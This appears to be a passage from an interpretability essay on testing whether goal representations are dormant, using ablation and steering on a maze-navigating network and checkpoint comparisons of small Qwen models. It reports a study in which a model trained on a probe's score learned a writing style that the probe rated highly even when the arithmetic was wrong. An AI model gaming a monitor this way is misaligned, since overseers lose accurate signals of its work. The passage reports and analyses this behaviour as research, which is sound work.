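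If a goal representation is dormant, ablating it should leave the model's behavior unchanged, and adding it through steering should shift behavior toward the goal. Both predictions follow from the definition, as long as the edits do what the experimenter intends. Inferring dormancy from the results is harder because it depends on assumptions that the two tests don't check.

Inferring dormancy from an unchanged route assumes that removing the representation could have changed the route. If the mouse already walks past the cheese, removing the cheese representation can't stop it from going there. The route will probably stay the same whether the representation is dormant, inert or outweighed, so an unchanged route is little evidence for any of the three. The probabilities of the mouse's moves are more informative. If the chance of turning towards the cheese falls from 2% to 0.2%, the representation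 was influencing the mouse even though the mouse almost never turned.

The ablation must also remove every carrier of the goal representation. Otherwise, the route may stay unchanged only because a backup or self-repair compensated for the loss.

A removal can even fail to remove anything. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 inputs into 8 activations and reconstruct them. Some pairs of inputs shared one direction, with one input pushing the activations forwards along it and the other pushing them backwards. Bal then trained a sparse autoencoder, which learned a single feature for each shared direction. These features can't be negative, so each switched on for only one input of its pair:

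| Input present | Position along the direction | Feature | Position after removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Removing the feature eliminates A but does not change B, because there is nothing to subtract. Adding −1 along the same direction still produces B. In the five cases Bal found, removal had exactly zero effect on the second input, while steering changed it strongly, with a ratio of intended to unintended change between 143 and 310. These two tests make B look dormant, although the network used it whenever it was present.

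Projecting out the whole direction would have revealed the mistake. An easier safeguard is to measure how much the removal changed the activations, since an edit that didn't change them can't test necessity. It is unclear how common this problem is in larger networks. In GPT-2 small, Bal found features that matched 7 of 83 chosen concepts, and one of the 7 never activated when its concept was present.

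Dormancy also requires the addition to work through the representation itself, and not through an unrelated pathway, as in the subspace illusion.

Finally, the resulting behaviour has to be pursuit of the goal, not a single triggered movement or pursuit of the agent's usual goal in a new place.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the two tests can contribute. Suppose an experimenter thinks beforehand that a representation is dormant with probability 20%, redundant with 30%, outweighed with 30% and inert with 20%. Suppose also that "removal does nothing, addition works" would occur in 90% of dormant cases, 70% of redundant ones, 60% of outweighed ones and 5% of inert ones. Bayes' rule then gives

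$$P(\text{dormant}\mid\text{result})=\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.3\times0.7+0.3\times0.6+0.2\times0.05}\approx 0.31$$

The result raises the probability of dormancy from 20% to 31%, mainly by making inertness unlikely. If the experimenter removes all the carriers together and measures probabilities, redundant and outweighed signals might pass in only 10% of cases each. The same calculation then gives a 72% probability of dormancy. Most of the evidence for dormancy therefore has to come from a thorough removal test.

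### Removing the competing goal

An outweighed goal should take over when its competitor is removed. In the maze, we can test this by removing the corner's attraction and checking whether the mouse goes to the cheese. To see which states this test can distinguish, suppose the corner signal contributes −6 to the log-odds of turning towards the cheese. An outweighed cheese signal contributes +2, and a dormant one contributes nothing at its present strength. In a third possible state, the corner signal blocks the cheese signal, which contributes +2 only when the corner signal is off.

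| Cheese signal | No edit | Cheese signal removed | Corner signal removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | 1.8% | 0.2% | 88.1% | 50% |
| Dormant | 0.2% | 0.2% | 50% | 50% |
| Blocked by the corner signal | 0.2% | 0.2% | 88.1% | 50% |

The percentages are the probabilities that the mouse turns towards the cheese. When the corner signal is removed, a mouse with no preference still turns towards the cheese half the time. An experimenter who removed only the corner signal might mistake some of these turns for pursuit of the cheese, so the design also needs a condition with both signals removed.

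Removing the cheese signal while the corner signal is on shows whether the corner signal outweighs the cheese signal or blocks it by gating it off. Removing an outweighed cheese signal lowers the small probability that the mouse turns toward the cheese, whereas removing a blocked one changes nothing. Removing the corner signal instead doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the mouse goes to the cheese in both.

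Weakening the competitor in steps would also show how close an outweighed goal is to taking over. If s is the remaining fraction of the corner signal, the log-odds in this example are

$$L(s)=2-6s$$

The mouse becomes more likely than not to turn toward the cheese when s, the corner signal's strength as a fraction of normal, drops below one third. A modest change to the network or its environment could therefore be enough to make the mouse go for the cheese. If the threshold were 1% instead, the cheese's influence would be much weaker relative to the corner's.

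Removing the mouse's attraction to the corner is difficult in practice. Turner found that subtracting the top-right vector has almost no effect. Zeroing channel 121 comes closer, but it weakened upward moves rather than the whole goal. Any stronger edit should leave the mouse able to navigate, which an experimenter can check by whether it still takes direct routes.

An alternative is to leave the network alone and balance the corner's pull. The experimenter builds a fork whose two branches end about equally far from the top-right corner, then puts cheese at the end of the left branch in one run and the right branch in another. Let b be any remaining bias towards the left, and c the amount that cheese adds to the log-odds of taking its own branch. The log-odds of going left are b + c in the first run and b − c in the second, so

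$$c=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(L_{\text{cheese left}}-L_{\text{cheese right}}\bigr)$$

The bias cancels out. A weak pull is much easier to see at a balanced fork. A pull of 0.5 in log-odds raises the probability of taking a branch from 50% to 62%, but if the corner has already lowered the log-odds to −6, the same pull raises it only from 0.2% to 0.4%. If c is clearly positive, the cheese influences the mouse and the corner has probably been outweighing it. If c is zero even at a balanced fork, it is unlikely that the corner is simply outweighing the cheese.

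### A proposed experiment on the n = 1 network

The network trained with n = 1 is a good candidate for a dormant goal. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right square, so every successful run ended at the cheese. Yet the trained mouse never detours to reach cheese elsewhere. The experiment described here is a proposal.

Turner's explanation is that cheese was never relevant to the network's decisions in training, so the network learned to go to the corner. This is plausible, but going to the cheese would have earned the same reward. The network may have learned to detect cheese and still relied on the corner to decide where to go.

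Neither Turner nor Mini and colleagues report whether the middle layers of this network track cheese, whether deleting the cheese from the image shifts the action probabilities, or whether adding a cheese signal attracts the mouse.

The experiment would use 1,000 mazes that have a decision square and have cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. The experimenter would find channels and choose edits on 500 of them, then run the tests on the other 500. As a positive control, the experimenter would repeat the procedure on the n = 5 network. Its channel numbers don't carry over to other networks, because separately trained networks can use the same channel for different things.

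A probe's accuracy alone can't show that the network represents the goal, which is the first condition for dormancy, because a probe on the raw image would probably do about as well. The experimenter could compare each channel's response to cheese with its response to an unfamiliar object of the same size, and with the responses of an untrained network. A channel that responds just as strongly to the unfamiliar object doesn't represent cheese specifically.

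The signal's natural strength is the response to cheese in the top-right square, where the cheese appeared in training. Small mazes are best for measuring this, because their top-right square is well inside the image, where the image's edge can't distort the response. The experimenter would then compare this value with the response to cheese elsewhere.

Deleting the cheese from the image removes the goal representation and all its backups at once, so it is a very thorough test of whether any of them matter. The test measures the change in log-odds at the decision square. If the mouse's most probable move changed in none of the 500 test mazes, the true rate of such changes would very probably be below 0.6%.

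The experimenter should repeat the deletion with the cheese in the top-right square. If the mouse then heads there less reliably, the network uses the cheese in the setting it was trained in, perhaps to locate the corner.

To add the goal representation, the experimenter records how cheese in the top-right square changes the chosen channels, then adds the same pattern of changes around an empty square in mazes without cheese. The experimenter should try the edit at half, one, two and four times its natural strength, with the mouse starting from several places. The result is the share of mazes in which the mouse reaches that square with the edit but not without it, compared with the share for the same edit to random channels. In mazes with cheese, the experimenter would also raise the response at the cheese's position to natural strength.

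The balanced fork is a good way to remove the top-right square's influence on this network. Starting the mouse on that square would be simpler, because it would already have reached its usual target. But in training the episode always ended when the mouse got there, so the network never learned what to do from that position.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| No channel responds more to cheese than to an unfamiliar object | There is no sign of a cheese representation at this layer |
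| Deleting the cheese makes the mouse less likely to turn towards where it was | The representation is in use but outweighed |
| Deleting the cheese matters only when it is in the top-right square | The representation is in use in its training context |
| The response is at natural strength everywhere, but neither deletion nor addition affects the n = 1 mouse | The representation is inert or gated |
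| The response is weak away from the corner, deletion does nothing, and raising it to natural strength attracts the mouse | The representation is dormant in these mazes |
| Only two or four times the natural strength attracts the mouse | The edit can control the mouse, but there is no good evidence of a dormant goal |

An inert or gated representation seems more likely than a dormant one. Convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole image, so a channel that responds to cheese in the corner may respond about as strongly to cheese elsewhere. In that case, the channel's response is already at full strength when the n = 1 mouse walks past the cheese. By the eighth layer, however, each activation depends on a wide area of the maze, so the response could also depend on the corner's surroundings.

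Recording the network's estimate of future reward would also help. This estimate is a separate output that the training algorithm used but that doesn't choose the mouse's moves. If moving the cheese changed this estimate but not the action probabilities, the representation would have a function in the network but no effect on behaviour.

Even a positive result would leave some doubt about which goal the experimenter had activated. The cheese was always in the corner during training, so adding a cheese signal might make the network represent the corner at the target square. The mouse would then be pursuing its usual goal in the wrong place. This would be the better explanation if channels that track the corner also shifted towards the target square.

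### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, can help show whether an unused goal representation is left over from earlier training or was never in use. Tests on the finished network can't show this.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, as it learned to solve maths problems. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the original model and all the checkpoints, rather than one per checkpoint, so each feature stood for the same direction throughout.

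The features that grew most during training were mostly related to formatting, such as starting a new step or marking up an equation. Du and colleagues added these features to the original model and measured its accuracy with and without requiring the answer tags that training had rewarded.

| Model | Right answer inside tags | Right answer in any format | Tags used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
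| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering at the best strength reproduced most of the change from training, but at twice that strength the model gave no correct answers in the required format. The features could evidently make the model use the new format before training strengthened them. It's unclear whether they were dormant, though, because the original model already used the tags in 9.2% of its answers, and Du and colleagues didn't test whether those answers depended on the features.

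For the removal test, Du and colleagues used a different set of features, associated with arithmetic. Removing these from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%. Adding them to the original model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 percentage points that training had gained in that comparison. The researchers observed that these features stay active while the trained model writes but fade in the original model, and concluded that the model needs a sustained computation, which a fixed addition can't supply.

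The paper shows that some features are sufficient for the format and others are necessary for arithmetic, but it doesn't report both tests for the formatting features that grew most. Removing a separate set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, but that accuracy score didn't take format into account. A better comparison would apply both tests to the same features at every checkpoint and score format and arithmetic separately. It would need many early checkpoints, since about 86% of the growth in features happened within the first 50 training steps.

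In the Stanford student report *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested one direction before and after further training. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a smaller model that had learned to combine given numbers into a target number. A probe at the end of the model's reasoning ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 98% of the time. They steered along the probe's direction, trained the model for 100 steps with the probe's score as its only reward, and then steered again.

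| Steering strength | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After: probe direction | After: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – | 23.7% | – |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

The figures are shares of correct answers. Accuracy collapsed because the model learned to write in a style that the probe scored highly, whether or not the arithmetic was right. After training, the probe's direction beat a random one by 8.3 percentage points at strength 1, up from 2.1. Another direction associated with correctness, which the training had not rewarded, had no such advantage. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training had turned an inert direction into a partly causal one.

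The evidence for this is weak. Steering along the probe's direction gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than steering along a random direction, but mostly because the random direction lowered accuracy. Compared with no steering, the probe's direction raised it by only 1.6 points. With about 100 starting points, the 8.3-point gap could well be chance, and the advantage reversed at strength 2. The design is still useful because it follows one direction through training and compares it with a similar direction that the training didn't reward. It also illustrates why researchers who call a representation inert should specify the checkpoint, since later training could connect the representation to behaviour.

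Checkpoints would be most informative if the experimenter deliberately tried to create a dormant goal. One could train a maze network with cheese anywhere until the mouse reliably pursued it, then continue training with cheese only in the top-right square. Checkpoints from the first stage would show which channels carried the cheese signal and how strong it was while in use. Brown and Young found that old preferences can survive a second stage of training, which gives some reason to think the signal would persist.

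Suppose the mouse stopped going to cheese outside the top-right square, and deleting the cheese no longer shifted its action probabilities. If the cheese signal had weakened, and restoring its earlier strength made the mouse pursue cheese there again, the goal was dormant. If the signal was as strong as before but no longer had an effect, either the later layers had stopped responding to it or another signal was blocking it. Making the same edit to a second network, trained from the start with cheese only in the top-right square, would show whether the edit worked because of the earlier goal or would make any mouse pursue cheese.
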